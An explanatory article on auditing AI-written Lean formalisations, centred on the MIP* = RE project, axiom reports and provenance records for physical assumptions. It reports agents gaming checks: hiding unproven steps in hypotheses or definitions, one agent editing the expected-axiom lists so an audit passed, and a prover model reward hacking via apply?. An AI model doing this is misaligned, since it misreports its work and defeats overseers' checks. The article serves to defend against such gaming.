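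The theorem is about a test in which a referee questions two players who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. The players are supposed to answer from a single polynomial, a formula such as 3x²y + 2. By the theorem, if they pass the test with high probability, then polynomials approximately describe how they answer. MIP\* = RE, a result about how much a referee can verify by questioning such players, depends on this theorem. An error in the analysis of an earlier version of the test affected the original proof of MIP\* = RE, so the replacement was a good candidate for machine checking.

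### One placeholder left and 114 declarations unfinished

The developers worked from a "blueprint", which linked each claim in the published paper to a Lean declaration. Agents first wrote the definitions and theorem statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, then replaced the placeholders one by one. A task counted as finished when its theorem compiled.

On 29 April 2026 only one explicit `sorry` remained, in the main theorem, but 114 of the blueprint's 283 target declarations were not fully formalised. Of those 114, 74 still had unsettled statements or dependencies, and the other 40 had a Lean statement but didn't yet count as complete. The number of explicit `sorry`s stayed at one through 8 May. By then the blueprint had grown to 672 target declarations as missing intermediate results came to light, and 292 were unfinished.

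The two counts differed because `sorry` marks only the gaps that an author leaves open. An agent could remove a `sorry` by adding the missing step to the lemma's hypotheses. The lemma then compiled, but anyone using it had to supply the step.

The main theorem itself was once the most extreme example. In a draft of 12 April, it took a structure called `MainFormalBridgePackage` as a hypothesis, and that structure contained the theorem's conclusion. Reduced to its logic, the draft looked like this:

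```lean
structure BridgePackage (Q : Prop) : Prop where
  witness : Q

theorem soundness (P Q : Prop) (passes : P)
    (bridge : BridgePackage Q) : Q :=
  bridge.witness
```

Here `P` stands for "the players pass the test" and `Q` for the conclusion about polynomials. The proof extracts `Q` from the structure and never uses `passes`, so the theorem establishes only that `Q` implies `Q`. `#print axioms soundness` would report no axioms.

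### Shortcuts in definitions and hypotheses

Another shortcut involved the Laplacian, a matrix that describes how a quantity varies between neighbouring points of a graph. The published proof starts from a sum over the graph's edges and shows that it equals M⁻¹I − K, where M is the number of points, I is the identity matrix and K describes a random walk on the graph. On 27 March an agent defined the edge operator as M⁻¹I − K instead of as that sum. Both sides of the identity were then the same by definition, so Lean accepted the one-word proof `rfl`.

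The same trick works for the school formula for 1 + 2 + … + n:

```lean
def sumTo (n : Nat) : Nat := n * (n + 1) / 2

theorem sum_formula (n : Nat) : sumTo n = n * (n + 1) / 2 := rfl
```

One theorem in the MIP\* = RE project was true, but the operator's definition, like the rest of the file, did not compute the edge sum that a later chapter needed to relate the graph to the players' answers. Automated reviewers noticed the problem after 29 days and called the result a "vacuous tautology". The repair defined the operator from the edge sum and proved that each of its entries equals the matching entry of M⁻¹I − K.

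The "self-improvement" lemma is supposed to take a measurement that roughly agrees with a player's answers and construct a sub-measurement with a better error bound. In quantum theory, a measurement assigns a matrix to each possible outcome, and these matrices add up to the identity. In a sub-measurement they may add up to less, which leaves some probability of no outcome. A version of the lemma from 9 April assumed, rather than proved, that a sub-measurement with the required properties existed. Its proof did not use the condition that the original measurement agrees with the player's answers, which is the starting point of the published argument. According to the project's records, the first issue reporting this assumption came 31 days after it was introduced.

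While working on the missing construction, an agent introduced another hypothesis, I ≤ Z, which is false in general. Z is the solution of an optimisation problem that requires it to be at least as large as every outcome's matrix. If there is one outcome and its matrix is the number ½, the smallest possible Z is also ½, which is less than 1, so the hypothesis fails. Any lemma that assumed I ≤ Z therefore could not be applied in that case, even though the kernel had correctly checked its proof. The final proof, dated 19 May, does not use the hypothesis.

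A statement can also be too weak. One lemma was meant to produce projectors (a special kind of matrix) close to a given measurement. The early Lean statement left out the closeness requirement, so an agent could satisfy it with the single number 1 on an unrelated one-dimensional space. An automated reviewer flagged the risk, but the change still entered the main code.

As with the braking rate written as a hypothesis or a definition, none of these shortcuts adds an entry to an axiom report.

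### Searching for suspicious names

On 11 May the developers added a "proof-debt scanner" to the checks that run on every relevant proposed change. It searches the names and statements of declarations linked to the paper's results for words that agents had used for unproven steps, including `Bridge`, `Residual`, `Package`, `Input`, `Hypotheses` and `Assumptions`. At first it only reported matches, but by the end of the day a match blocked the merge. A second scanner compares each hypothesis with the theorem's conclusion and flags pairs that share most of their distinctive terms.

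To see how the problem had developed, the developers ran the final version of the proof-debt scanner on 23 dated copies of the project:

| Date in 2026 | Flagged declarations |
|---|---|
| 22 March | 1 |
| 9 April | 4 |
| 6 May | 63 |
| 11 May to 5 June | 0 |

The drop to zero doesn't show that the proof was complete. An optimisation lemma behind the self-improvement result remained unproven until 19 May, and the scanner couldn't be expected to flag it because it only matches words. An agent could also pass the scanner by giving a hypothesis a harmless name, so the drop alone doesn't show that agents repaired the flagged declarations. The developers report that agents did repair them on the branches they inspected.

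The second scanner found matches in only one of the 23 copies, from 21 April, where a hypothesis contained all 11 of the conclusion's distinctive terms. Once both scanners could block changes, they rarely did. Of 4,113 recorded runs on proposed changes up to 16 July, 49 failed, 42 of them because of timeouts and similar technical faults. The proof-debt scanner caused one failure, and labels marking a statement as unfaithful to the paper caused the other six. The developers say the scanners blocked so few changes because review and proving sessions had already caught most defects. Some agents may also have learned to avoid the forbidden words.

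How well a search for names works depends on how authors name their assumptions. In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, an economics formalisation, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) deliberately use six hypotheses they call "bridges" to stand for large results. Only two have `Bridge` in their Lean names. Another, `AverageUtilityHardDirection`, assumes the harder half of a theorem about preferences, and its name contains none of the words that the MIP\* = RE developers list as examples. The audited theorems depend only on Lean's three standard mathematical axioms, but Li and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the theorems have no assumptions.

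### Why honest repairs brought placeholders back

On 8 May the MIP\* = RE developers rejected a change that would have removed the last `sorry` by adding two unproven hypotheses to the main theorem. Over the next two days, a co-author of the original mathematical paper compared nine Lean statements with the published ones, starting from the main theorem, and opened an issue for each discrepancy. From 11 May, the agents had standing instructions to restore the paper's exact statement even if this brought back a `sorry`.

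One such repair involved a lemma about variance. Its Lean version had three extra hypotheses, each assuming a bound that the paper doesn't assume. An agent kept the conditional version as a helper, restored the paper's statement with a `sorry`, and recorded the missing step as a task. A later session proved that step. Between the two sessions, the project had one more placeholder than before the repair, although it had lost no proven results.

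Repairs like this raised the number of placeholders from one to a peak of ten during May. The higher count was more informative because each restored `sorry` marked an unproven step that people previously had to find by reading hypotheses. Each restored `sorry` also put `sorryAx` back into the axiom reports of theorems that used the restored lemma.

The last placeholder was removed on 23 May, after the developers had corrected the theorem. The published version allowed a sampling parameter k to be zero, which makes the permitted error zero and the conclusion false in some cases. The Lean theorem requires k to be positive and now depends only on the three standard mathematical axioms. One of the original paper's authors and the project team also read the theorem's statement and all the definitions behind it, down to Lean's basic constructions.

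### An agent edits the list of expected axioms

The developers introduced their audit of axiom lists on 16 April. The day before, a change had added a classical theorem whose proof was missing, and an automated issue tracker found `sorryAx` among its dependencies. The developers reverted the change and then wrote the unproven classical result as an explicit hypothesis. This removed `sorryAx` from the report without proving the result, much as the agents' shortcuts did. But the developers openly presented the result as conditional, and the quantum theorem doesn't use it.

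On 20 May the audit failed because the self-improvement theorem depended on a helper lemma that still contained a `sorry`. An agent assigned to repair the failure left the lemma unproved and added the axiom that marks a missing proof to two lists of expected axioms so that the audit would pass. Another audit detected the edit fourteen minutes later. The next repair restored both lists and proved the lemma, so the relaxed check never reached the main branch. The developers found no other case in which an agent had relaxed these lists.

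The agent could edit the lists of expected axioms because they were in the same repository as the proofs. A `#guard_msgs` comment has the same weakness, since anyone who can edit the proof can usually edit the expected output too. The project already loads its instructions for automated reviewers from the main branch, so that a proposed change can't weaken its own review. Loading the expected axioms from there too would presumably have made the agent's edit ineffective.

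### Axiom reports for three prover models

An axiom report is more useful when someone other than the proof's writer has fixed the theorem's statement, as is usual in benchmarks for prover models (language models trained to write proofs). Evaluation software typically compiles each proof and searches for `sorry`. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) also appended `#print axioms` to each proof that compiled and recompiled the file.

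One study tested Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B on two mathematics benchmarks and two physics benchmarks. The models either wrote whole proofs independently or were used in a tree search, which breaks a problem into smaller goals and spends more attempts on the promising ones.

Only DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced apparently successful proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, and only on PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems:

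| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Depended on `sorryAx` | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Going from 32 to 128 whole-proof attempts seemed to solve five more problems before the audit, but only one more after it. In the longest tree search, 43 percent of the apparent solutions were incomplete. These counts come from a single benchmark run, so the exact proportions may not be typical. The audit found that no successful proof by the Goedel or Kimina models depended on `sorryAx`.

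The incomplete proofs used a tactic called `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful lemma. Under some conditions it leaves a gap without producing the warning that evaluation software checks for. DeepSeek's developers had already reported this in Lean 4.9.0, and Bodla and Yang confirmed that proofs with the same pattern still depended on `sorryAx` in version 4.15.0. Bodla and Yang first screened for known signs of the problem, such as `apply?` combined with certain lemmas about the sizes of infinite sets. They also ran the axiom report on every successful proof, including those without the known signs, and counted a proof as incomplete only if `sorryAx` appeared in its report.

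They call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model need not have intended this, because training could have favoured a pattern that passed the checks. They also note that their audit covers only the dependencies Lean reports and doesn't independently validate what the theorems mean.

When a benchmark supplies the statement, a missing proof usually has to show up as an axiom. If agents also write the definitions and statements, as in the MIP\* = RE project, they can build unproven assumptions into any of those too.

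### One theorem in a library of two million lines

In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, Chow, Liao and Qin (2026) distinguish the checks on a theorem from the state of the library around it. Hamilton proved in 1982 that a finite three-dimensional space without a boundary can be given a shape with constant positive curvature, like a sphere's, if it has positive Ricci curvature (a kind of average curvature in each direction). The Lean project contains about 1.9 million lines, and its workflow is related to an earlier proposal for human-supervised teams of AI agents.

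Chow and colleagues call a theorem "closed" if Lean accepts its exact statement, its proof compiles, and its axiom report contains neither `sorryAx` nor an axiom added by the project. Their two final theorems meet this standard, depending only on the three standard mathematical axioms. They explicitly don't claim that the rest of the repository is free of placeholders. Searching the whole repository for `sorry` can therefore find unfinished lemmas that have no bearing on Hamilton's theorem. The DeepSeek proofs showed that a text search can also miss a relevant gap.

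None of this shows that the Lean theorem is Hamilton's theorem. Its hypotheses use the definitions `isClosedThreeManifold` and `admitsPositiveRicci`, and its conclusions use `admitsConstantPositiveSectionalCurvature` and `isSphericalSpaceForm`. If `isSphericalSpaceForm` were true of every space, that part of the conclusion would be trivial, and the axiom report could look the same. Chow and colleagues expect AI to produce more formal proofs than people can read line by line, and argue that human reviewers should concentrate on definitions and theorem statements.

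This is a reasonable division of work for a finished proof. If the final theorem is stated correctly and has a clean axiom report, its proof must have established every hypothesis hidden in the lemmas it uses. Reading the lemmas matters more while a project is unfinished, as the MIP\* = RE repairs show. The final statement and every definition it relies on need careful reading whether or not the project is finished.

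Some recent disagreements have been about whether the final formal statement matches the claim made for it. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, released with a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues objected that the Lean theorem establishes less than the accompanying paper claims. Coretto also cites three independent formalisation projects that found formal statements that differed from the intended claims. The kernel can't detect this kind of error, so two of those projects also compared the formal statements with the informal ones themselves.

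### Physical premises as hypotheses

A proof can assume claims about the world, just as it can assume unproven mathematics. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Proof*, Simas (2026) argues that any physical system with a fixed amount of energy can produce only a limited amount of proof, because keeping each irreversible record of evidence uses energy. Simas uses Lean to check the arithmetic and bookkeeping, and says that all the physical content comes from explicit premises or cited experimental results.

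The central arithmetic is simple. A version with whole numbers, written here for illustration, might look like this:

```lean
theorem budget_exceeded (budget cost : Nat) (records : Nat → Nat)
    (cost_pos : 0 < cost)
    (unbounded : ∀ b, ∃ n, b < records n) :
    ∃ n, budget < cost * records n := by
  obtain ⟨n, h⟩ := unbounded budget
  exact ⟨n, Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le h
    (Nat.le_mul_of_pos_left (records n) cost_pos)⟩
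```

If each record uses part of a fixed budget, and larger tasks need ever more records, then some task will exceed the budget. For example, if the budget is 100, each record uses 2, and a task needs one record for each unit of size, then a task of size 51 would need 102. The theorem takes both premises as hypotheses, so an axiom report for it would list at most Lean's standard axioms.

The theorem is about physics only if the reader interprets `cost` as energy. It would be equally valid if `cost` were the price of a notebook. For the physical interpretation, Simas relies on Landauer's principle, which puts the minimum energy for an irreversible bit at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and he cites experiments that he says confirm it to within 10 percent. Lean checks neither this principle nor the more debatable claim that a proof must leave physical records of this kind to count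 as a proof for somebody, so readers have to assess both from the paper's argument and the experiments it cites.

Simas at least identifies his premises as physical and gives reasons for them. A language model could write a hypothesis such as `0 < cost` or `8 ≤ rate` without a source, and Lean would treat it the same way.

### Mathematical shortcuts and invented facts

None of these projects measured how often language models invent claims about a real system and nobody validates them. The 63 flagged declarations in the MIP\* = RE project were statements containing suspicious words, and the incomplete DeepSeek proofs were missing mathematics. The game-modelling study by Djaffal and colleagues comes closer, but it compared the language models' work with reference models, not with a physical system. These figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a safety proof contains an invented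 braking rate.

The agents' general behaviour probably carries over to safety proofs. When a check counted placeholders, agents sometimes removed them by moving the missing step into a hypothesis or definition. One agent facing a check that compared axiom lists changed the list. An agent told to produce a safety proof with a clean axiom report could use similar workarounds.

Some evidence also suggests that language models will often have gaps to fill. Coretto formalised five classical results in statistics and traced the 32 mathematical conditions that their proofs needed. The published sources stated 22 of these and omitted 9. The remaining one was a step that the usual argument didn't justify, although statisticians already knew how to fix it. The five results aren't a representative sample, but they are standard and well known to experts. An engineer's informal description of a vehicle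 could easily leave out more.

Invented facts about the world are probably harder to catch than the mathematical shortcuts. The MIP\* = RE reviewers had a published paper and could see when a Lean hypothesis wasn't in it. But if an engineer's request doesn't mention a braking rate, a reviewer has nothing to compare the assumed rate of 8 with.

The mathematical shortcuts also tended to cause problems later. For example, the false Laplacian definition blocked a proof in another chapter because it lacked the sum that the proof needed. An invented braking rate of 8 m/s² doesn't cause this kind of problem, because every later calculation can use it and will show the car stopping in time.

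Finally, mathematicians could settle a doubtful hypothesis by proving it or finding a counterexample, as they did for I ≤ Z with a single number, but settling the braking rate requires measuring the brakes.

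## Finding who introduced an assumption and whether anyone checked it

Suppose `#print axioms` lists `rate_min` for a car's safety theorem, and `#check` shows that `rate_min` puts the braking rate at 8 m/s² or more. A reviewer then knows what the theorem assumes, but not which lemmas use the assumption, who wrote it, why they chose 8, or whether anyone has tested the brakes. The proof shows which lemmas use it. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle don't record the author's reasons or any tests of the real car, so the project has to keep its own record of those.

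### Tracing the path to an axiom

Consider a slightly larger model, in which a sensor detects an obstacle, the controller takes a moment to react, and the car then brakes. The theorem `safe` says that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. Leaving out library results and the symbols for the quantities themselves, its dependencies are:

```
safe               uses  total_distance, range_min, still
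total_distance     uses  reaction_distance, braking_distance
reaction_distance  uses  speed_max, delay_max
braking_distance   uses  speed_max, rate_min
```

The five names that appear only on the right are axioms: the sensor detects obstacles at least 40 m away, the obstacle stands still, the car travels at 20 m/s or less, it starts to brake within 0.5 s, and it brakes at 8 m/s² or more. The car therefore covers at most 10 m before braking and 25 m while braking, so it stops within 35 m.

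The axiom report for `safe` lists all five but not the links between them. A program can recover the links with a search much like the one behind `#print axioms`, if it also remembers how it reached each item:

```
findPath(start, axiom):
    queue       = [start]
    cameFrom    = {start: nothing}
    while queue is not empty:
        c = remove the first item of queue
        if c is axiom: follow cameFrom back to start and return the path
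        for each d in used(c):
            if d has no entry in cameFrom:
                cameFrom[d] = c
                add d to the end of queue
    return "no path"
```

For `rate_min`, the search returns `safe` → `total_distance` → `braking_distance` → `rate_min`. It visits nearer items first, so it always finds a shortest path.

A theorem may depend on an axiom through more than one lemma. `safe` depends on `speed_max` through both `reaction_distance` and `braking_distance`, so reproving only one of them without the axiom would leave it in the report. Someone who wants to remove an axiom needs a list of every result that uses it directly. A program can produce that list by visiting everything `safe` depends on, directly or indirectly, and keeping the items whose own statement or proof mentions the axiom.

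For years, Lean users have wanted to find which part of a proof introduces an axiom. When Kudryashov (2019) asked how to do this in *Which function causes dependency on an axiom?*, Rob Lewis suggested manually turning pieces of the proof into separate definitions, or writing a tactic to do the search. In *Checking which axioms are used in a project*, Brasca (2025) adapted a linter, a program that comments on code as the author writes it, to flag only the declarations that depend on `Classical.choice`. In Rocq, a program can get the whole dependency graph from the `traverse` function, documented in Rocq Prover's *Module Assumptions*.

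The package gonzalgo, listed on Lean's package index Reservoir with an index of libraries dated August 2026, is meant to answer several of these questions. According to its developer, it finds the step that introduced an axiom, separates results that use the axiom directly from those that inherit it, and estimates how much of the use authors could avoid. It works on Lean and on Metamath, another proof system.

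### Used by the proof, but not needed by the theorem

The path shows how this proof uses the axiom. Another proof of the same theorem might do without it. Suppose the team tests the brakes and is willing to vouch for 7 m/s² but not for 8. After the 10 m of reaction distance, the car has 30 m left in which to stop:

```lean
axiom rate : Nat
axiom rate_min  : 8 ≤ rate   -- written by a language model
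axiom rate_test : 7 ≤ rate   -- supported by brake tests

theorem stops : 20 * 20 ≤ 2 * rate * 30 := by
  have h := rate_min
  omega
```

The report for `stops` lists `rate_min`. Lean still accepts the proof if the author replaces `rate_min` with `rate_test`, because 60 × 7 = 420 is more than 400. The untested claim then disappears from the report, although the theorem's statement hasn't changed. The study of ontological arguments in Lean removed several unnecessary axioms in a similar way.

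A proof that avoids an axiom shows that the theorem doesn't need it, but failing to find such a proof shows very little, since the author may have missed one. To show that the theorem needs *some* claim about the brakes, the author can describe a case in which every other assumption holds but the theorem is false. Braking at 6 m/s² is such a case, because the car then needs more than 33 m to stop.

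The theorem holds for any rate of at least 6⅔ m/s², so the team could test for 7 m/s² instead of trying to establish 8.

### A record for each postulate

For the questions that the proof can't answer, the project can keep a provenance record of each postulate. It should give the postulate's name and exact claim, its source, its author (a person or a language model), the commit that introduced it, and its status. A commit is a saved change in the project's version history. For the five assumptions behind `safe`, before anyone has tested the brakes, the record might look like this:

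| Name | Claim | Author | Source | Commit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `speed_max` | Speed is at most 20 m/s | Engineer | Speed limiter specification | `a17` | Validated in track tests |
| `delay_max` | Braking starts within 0.5 s | Language model | None | `b02` | Validated against timing logs |
| `range_min` | The sensor's range is at least 40 m | Engineer | Supplier's data sheet | `a17` | Validated in sensor tests |
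| `rate_min` | Braking rate is at least 8 m/s² | Language model | None | `b02` | Not checked |
| `still` | The obstacle does not move | Engineer | Project brief | `a17` | Not checked |

Let R be the set of postulates in the assumption report and V the set that somebody has validated. The unvalidated set U contains the members of R that are not in V:

```
R = {speed_max, delay_max, range_min, rate_min, still}
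V = {speed_max, delay_max, range_min}
U = R − V = {rate_min, still}
```

Two claims need evidence, including `still`, which an engineer wrote and nobody has checked. A language model wrote `delay_max`, but the timing logs support it, so knowing who wrote a claim isn't enough to tell whether it needs evidence.

The calculation compares only names, so it can miss a changed claim. Suppose the claim in `range_min` was originally 30 m, and the sensor tests confirmed it. The proof failed because the car needs 35 m, so a proving agent changed the claim to 40 m in a later commit. The name is still in V, but the tests don't support the new claim. The correct unvalidated set is {`range_min`, `rate_min`, `still`}.

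Chow and colleagues similarly say of proofs that a formalisation's status belongs to a particular declaration at a particular revision of the source. A project can enforce this for postulates by storing a hash of each validated claim, which is a short code computed from the claim's text that changes when the text does. The hash should also cover the definitions that the claim uses, in case someone redefines "range". The MIP\* = RE developers did something comparable for their main theorem, exporting its statement and every definition behind it into a single file and adding an automatic check for changes to the exported statement.

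If someone replaces `rate_min` with a definition that sets `rate` to 8, the claim disappears from both R and U without any test of the brakes. U is complete only if R tracks every postulate behind the theorem. A project can work towards this by putting all claims about the car in one file, as axioms or as hypotheses of the final theorem, and having a person check the definitions for any that remain. Some postulates, such as the token game's assumption that an active protocol never switches off, have no line of code to tag, so somebody has to notice them and write them down.

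### Tools that track origin or review status

Several projects published in 2026 keep parts of such a record, and most of them link formal mathematics to a written source. *LeanFlow* (2026), a case study in translating mathematical documents into Lean, aims to record the pages, equations or references that justify each generated declaration. This covers definitions as well as axioms, so an author who changed an axiom into a definition such as `rate := 8` would still need a source for it.

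Other tools also record review status. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for building large Lean theories from published mathematics, marks each formalisation as a candidate or, after an independent review, as approved. Once a definition is approved, only one designated agent may change its type or content, to resolve incompatibilities. The system refers defects in the sources to people.

The tool LeanTrail compares a paper with a Lean project and assigns each item in the paper one of five states. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), its developers tested it on 98 items from three projects, for which human annotators had agreed on the correct states. It assigned the correct state to about 92 percent of them. A language model judges whether a Lean statement matches the paper, but it considers only candidates that ordinary software has retrieved, and it never certifies a proof. Because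 some of the states are wrong, a reviewer can use them to decide what to check first but still needs to check the items themselves.

*AutoAssumption* (2026) deals with code instead of published mathematics. It searches for machine-learning algorithms by varying the assumptions behind them. Its workflow requires every object in the Lean file to correspond to a definition in a document, and every definition in the document to correspond to a named part of the code. The workflow checks that the main theorem depends only on Lean's standard foundations, then adds the Lean file's hash to a provenance record.

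Finished theorems can also have a public record. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, reported in 2026 that Kim Morrison had launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. Palomar rechecks the proofs and publishes each theorem's exact statement, the libraries it uses and the reviewers' comments. The MIP\* = RE project registered its main theorem, the result about the two-player test, in Palomar.

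These records help a reader compare a formal statement with a paper or a program. For `rate_min`, this comparison would be only a first step, because a data sheet that lists 8 m/s² may describe a different car or new tyres. The record therefore needs a separate entry for evidence about the car itself.

### What version history shows

Version history can help fill in the author column. The command `git blame` shows which account last changed each line, but that change may only have corrected the spacing. The command `git log -S "rate_min"` finds the commits that added or removed the name. With either command, the account may belong to someone who didn't write the line.

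The MIP\* = RE project shows how large the second problem can be. Language models made all 2,778 of its commits, yet Git attributes 2,314 of them, or 83.3 percent, to human accounts. According to *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, agents running on the developers' computers had used the developers' default Git credentials. Some of the 2,314 commits name an agent as co-author, which brings the number of commits that identify an agent to 788.

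Separate accounts for agents avoid the confusion if a project sets them up at the start, but they still show only who committed a line. An engineer who commits a file with forty assumptions may have read none of them, so each assumption needs a separate entry in the record that names the person who judged it to be true and gives the date.

### Twenty-five questions for people to decide

The same project had a procedure for such judgements. When an agent or reviewer suspected that the published proof and the Lean version disagreed, the rules required a "gap note" instead of a quiet change to the Lean statement. The note identified the step and stated the problem in a form that someone could refute. Human supervisors then decided whether to correct the published claim, repair the Lean version, or close the note without changing either, and agents carried out the decision.

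One note concerned this inequality, which the published proof uses to keep an error bound under control as the number of variables m grows:

(1 + 1/(100m)) × (m² + 3) ≤ (m + 1)²

The paper says the inequality holds because m is at least 2. But the argument starts at m = 1, where the inequality fails because the left side is 1.01 × 4 = 4.04 and the right side is 4. The developers repaired the proof by finding a tighter bound for another part of the error, which reduced the left side to 2.42 at m = 1.

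The project opened 25 gap notes between 29 April and 12 June 2026 and had closed all of them by 23 June:

| Outcome | Notes |
|---|---|
| No discrepancy found | 9 |
| Repair to the formalisation | 13 |
| Correction to a theorem's statement | 3 |

The nine notes without a discrepancy are also useful, because they record doubts that someone considered and why those doubts were unfounded. Until a note was resolved, the affected declarations and everything that depended on them carried a marker linking to the note. A reader of a later theorem could therefore see that the theorem depended on an open question, much as U shows which of a theorem's postulates still lack evidence.

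The notes were also few enough for people to handle. The project's reviews produced more than 21,000 comments and reports, mostly from automated accounts, and nobody could have ruled on each one.

The mathematicians could settle a gap note with a proof or a calculation, but a postulate about a car has to be checked by other methods, each of which tests something different.

### Ways to test a postulate

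**A concrete model**, like the earlier instance of the `Vehicle` record, shows only that the postulates are consistent. A car that brakes at 50 m/s² could satisfy all five claims behind `safe`, although no ordinary car can brake that hard.

**Counterexample search** looks for values that make a claim false. Isabelle has two tools for this. Quickcheck evaluates the claim on many generated values, while Nitpick translates it into a finite search problem for a solver. Here Quickcheck can look for a car that brakes at 4 m/s² or more but can't stop within 30 m:

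```isabelle
lemma
  fixes rate :: nat
  assumes "4 ≤ rate"
  shows "20 * 20 ≤ 2 * rate * 30"
  quickcheck
```

A counterexample search should report a value such as `rate = 4`, which shows that the assumption is too weak for the conclusion. If the assumption is `8 ≤ rate`, no counterexample exists. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove a claim, because the tools try only a limited range of cases. They are most useful for general mathematical claims, such as the false hypothesis I ≤ Z in the MIP\* = RE project, and can't determine how well a particular car brakes.

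**Measurement** can test the assumption that a car always brakes at 8 m/s² or more. A car that stops from 20 m/s in 24 m has braked at an average of 400/48, or about 8.3 m/s². The result applies only to the test conditions, perhaps a dry track, new tyres and an empty boot, and a few successful stops are weak evidence against rare failures. Suppose one stop in a hundred falls below 8 m/s², independently of the others. The chance that 30 test stops all reach 8 m/s² is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, so the test would probably miss the problem. If one stop in ten fell short, the test would still miss the problem about 4 percent of the time.

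**A runtime monitor** checks the model's assumptions while the system operates. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for the KeYmaera family of provers, derives such monitors from the formal model and proves them correct. The monitor checks whether the model allows the change between successive sensor readings and, if not, can trigger a fallback action. As long as the readings pass and are accurate, the model's safety proof also applies to the real system.

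Under the model in the braking example, a car braking from 20 m/s has slowed to at most 16 m/s after half a second. If the sensors show 18 m/s, the real deceleration is about 4 m/s², and the monitor raises an alarm. By then the car has travelled 9.5 m of its 30 m, so it has 20.5 m left but needs another 40.5 m to stop. Checking more often wouldn't help, because at 4 m/s² the car needed 50 m from the start.

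The alarm would be more useful if an earlier, harmless stop triggered it. The controller could then lower the car's top speed to 15 m/s, from which the car can stop within 30 m even if it brakes at only 4 m/s². But gentle braking doesn't show how hard the car can brake, so the monitor may need a brake test before the journey.

### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. Over more than eight months of reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs:

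| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied the same update twice when the network duplicated a message |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request several times |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that every program had passed if the prover crashed |
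| Protocols | 0 | None |

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In the researchers' test, one user stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second user saw "Request" and posted "Reply". The network then delivered the "NA" message again, so a third user could see "Reply" while the original entry had gone back to "NA". Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the model says. They are right, and the braking theorem likewise holds for cars that brake at 8 m/s².

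Three other bugs came from wrong assumptions about disks. Verdi, for example, could lose data if a server crashed after removing an old copy of its state but before safely writing the new one. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang.

The specification bugs are harder to see because nothing goes wrong in the running system. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers didn't consider this a bug, because they understood the promised property differently, so even experts on the system disagreed about what the specification should have said.

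These numbers come from three research prototypes, so they can't be used to estimate a general failure rate. The absence of protocol bugs in them is still good evidence that the proofs helped. In a sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems, the researchers found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

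The study's findings also suggest testing the interface components. The faulty ones typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers' testing toolkit ran Verdi's shim layer without the verified code and checked whether the layer behaved as the proof assumed. It also duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and simulated operating-system errors. Together with the toolkit's checks on specifications and verification tools, these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. For a car, the equivalent would be testing the brakes, sensor and controller separately against the postulates, including on wet roads and with worn parts.

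The researchers automated the IronFleet experiment to test specifications. Their tool disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may not require what those pieces were meant to do. The tool needed 18 to 8,015 attempts on average to find the IronFleet problem, depending on the function.

### When a language model writes the evidence too

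A provenance record is text, so a language model can make one up. An agent told to empty the unvalidated set could invent a source for 8 m/s², write a test that always passes and mark the claim as validated. Such a test is also easy to write by accident. One of the bugs in Chapar was in an example program, which was supposed to check that a photo was visible once its announcement was visible. The check tested the announcement again instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

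One response is to require **independent evidence**, which the language model can't produce by writing text. For `rate_min`, this could be the raw log from a brake test, which the test equipment saves where agents can read but not change it. A reviewer can recompute the rate from the speeds and distances in the log. The reviewer should also run the agent's analysis on a log from a car known to brake at only 4 m/s². If the analysis still reports a pass, its results can't be trusted. Fonseca and colleagues tested verification tools the same way, by giving them tasks that should fail.

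**Separate reviewers** are another safeguard. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers who didn't write a specification should write its tests. Tau Ceti, a library of formal mathematics written entirely by AI, combines human review of plans with adversarial review of the AI's work. A second language model is a weaker check than a person with new evidence, since it may accept the same invented number. The MIP\* = RE developers warn that automated reviewers can share the proving agents' bias towards code that compiles. Either kind of reviewer can do little to check a value such as "8 m/s²" without a log to compare it with.

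A project can also keep **a protected list of accepted assumptions** outside the files that the proving agent can edit. This would stop an agent from approving its own axiom, as one did when it relaxed the MIP\* = RE audit. In *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a program generates algebraic counterexamples with Lean proofs, and an outside judge decides which axioms those proofs may use. The generator's claim that a result is valid doesn't count without the judge's receipt. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) plans a similar division, in which the prover may change proofs but not reviewed statements or definitions. If a statement turns out to be wrong, it goes back for correction and another review. This workflow hasn't yet produced any real formalisations, so its effectiveness is unknown.

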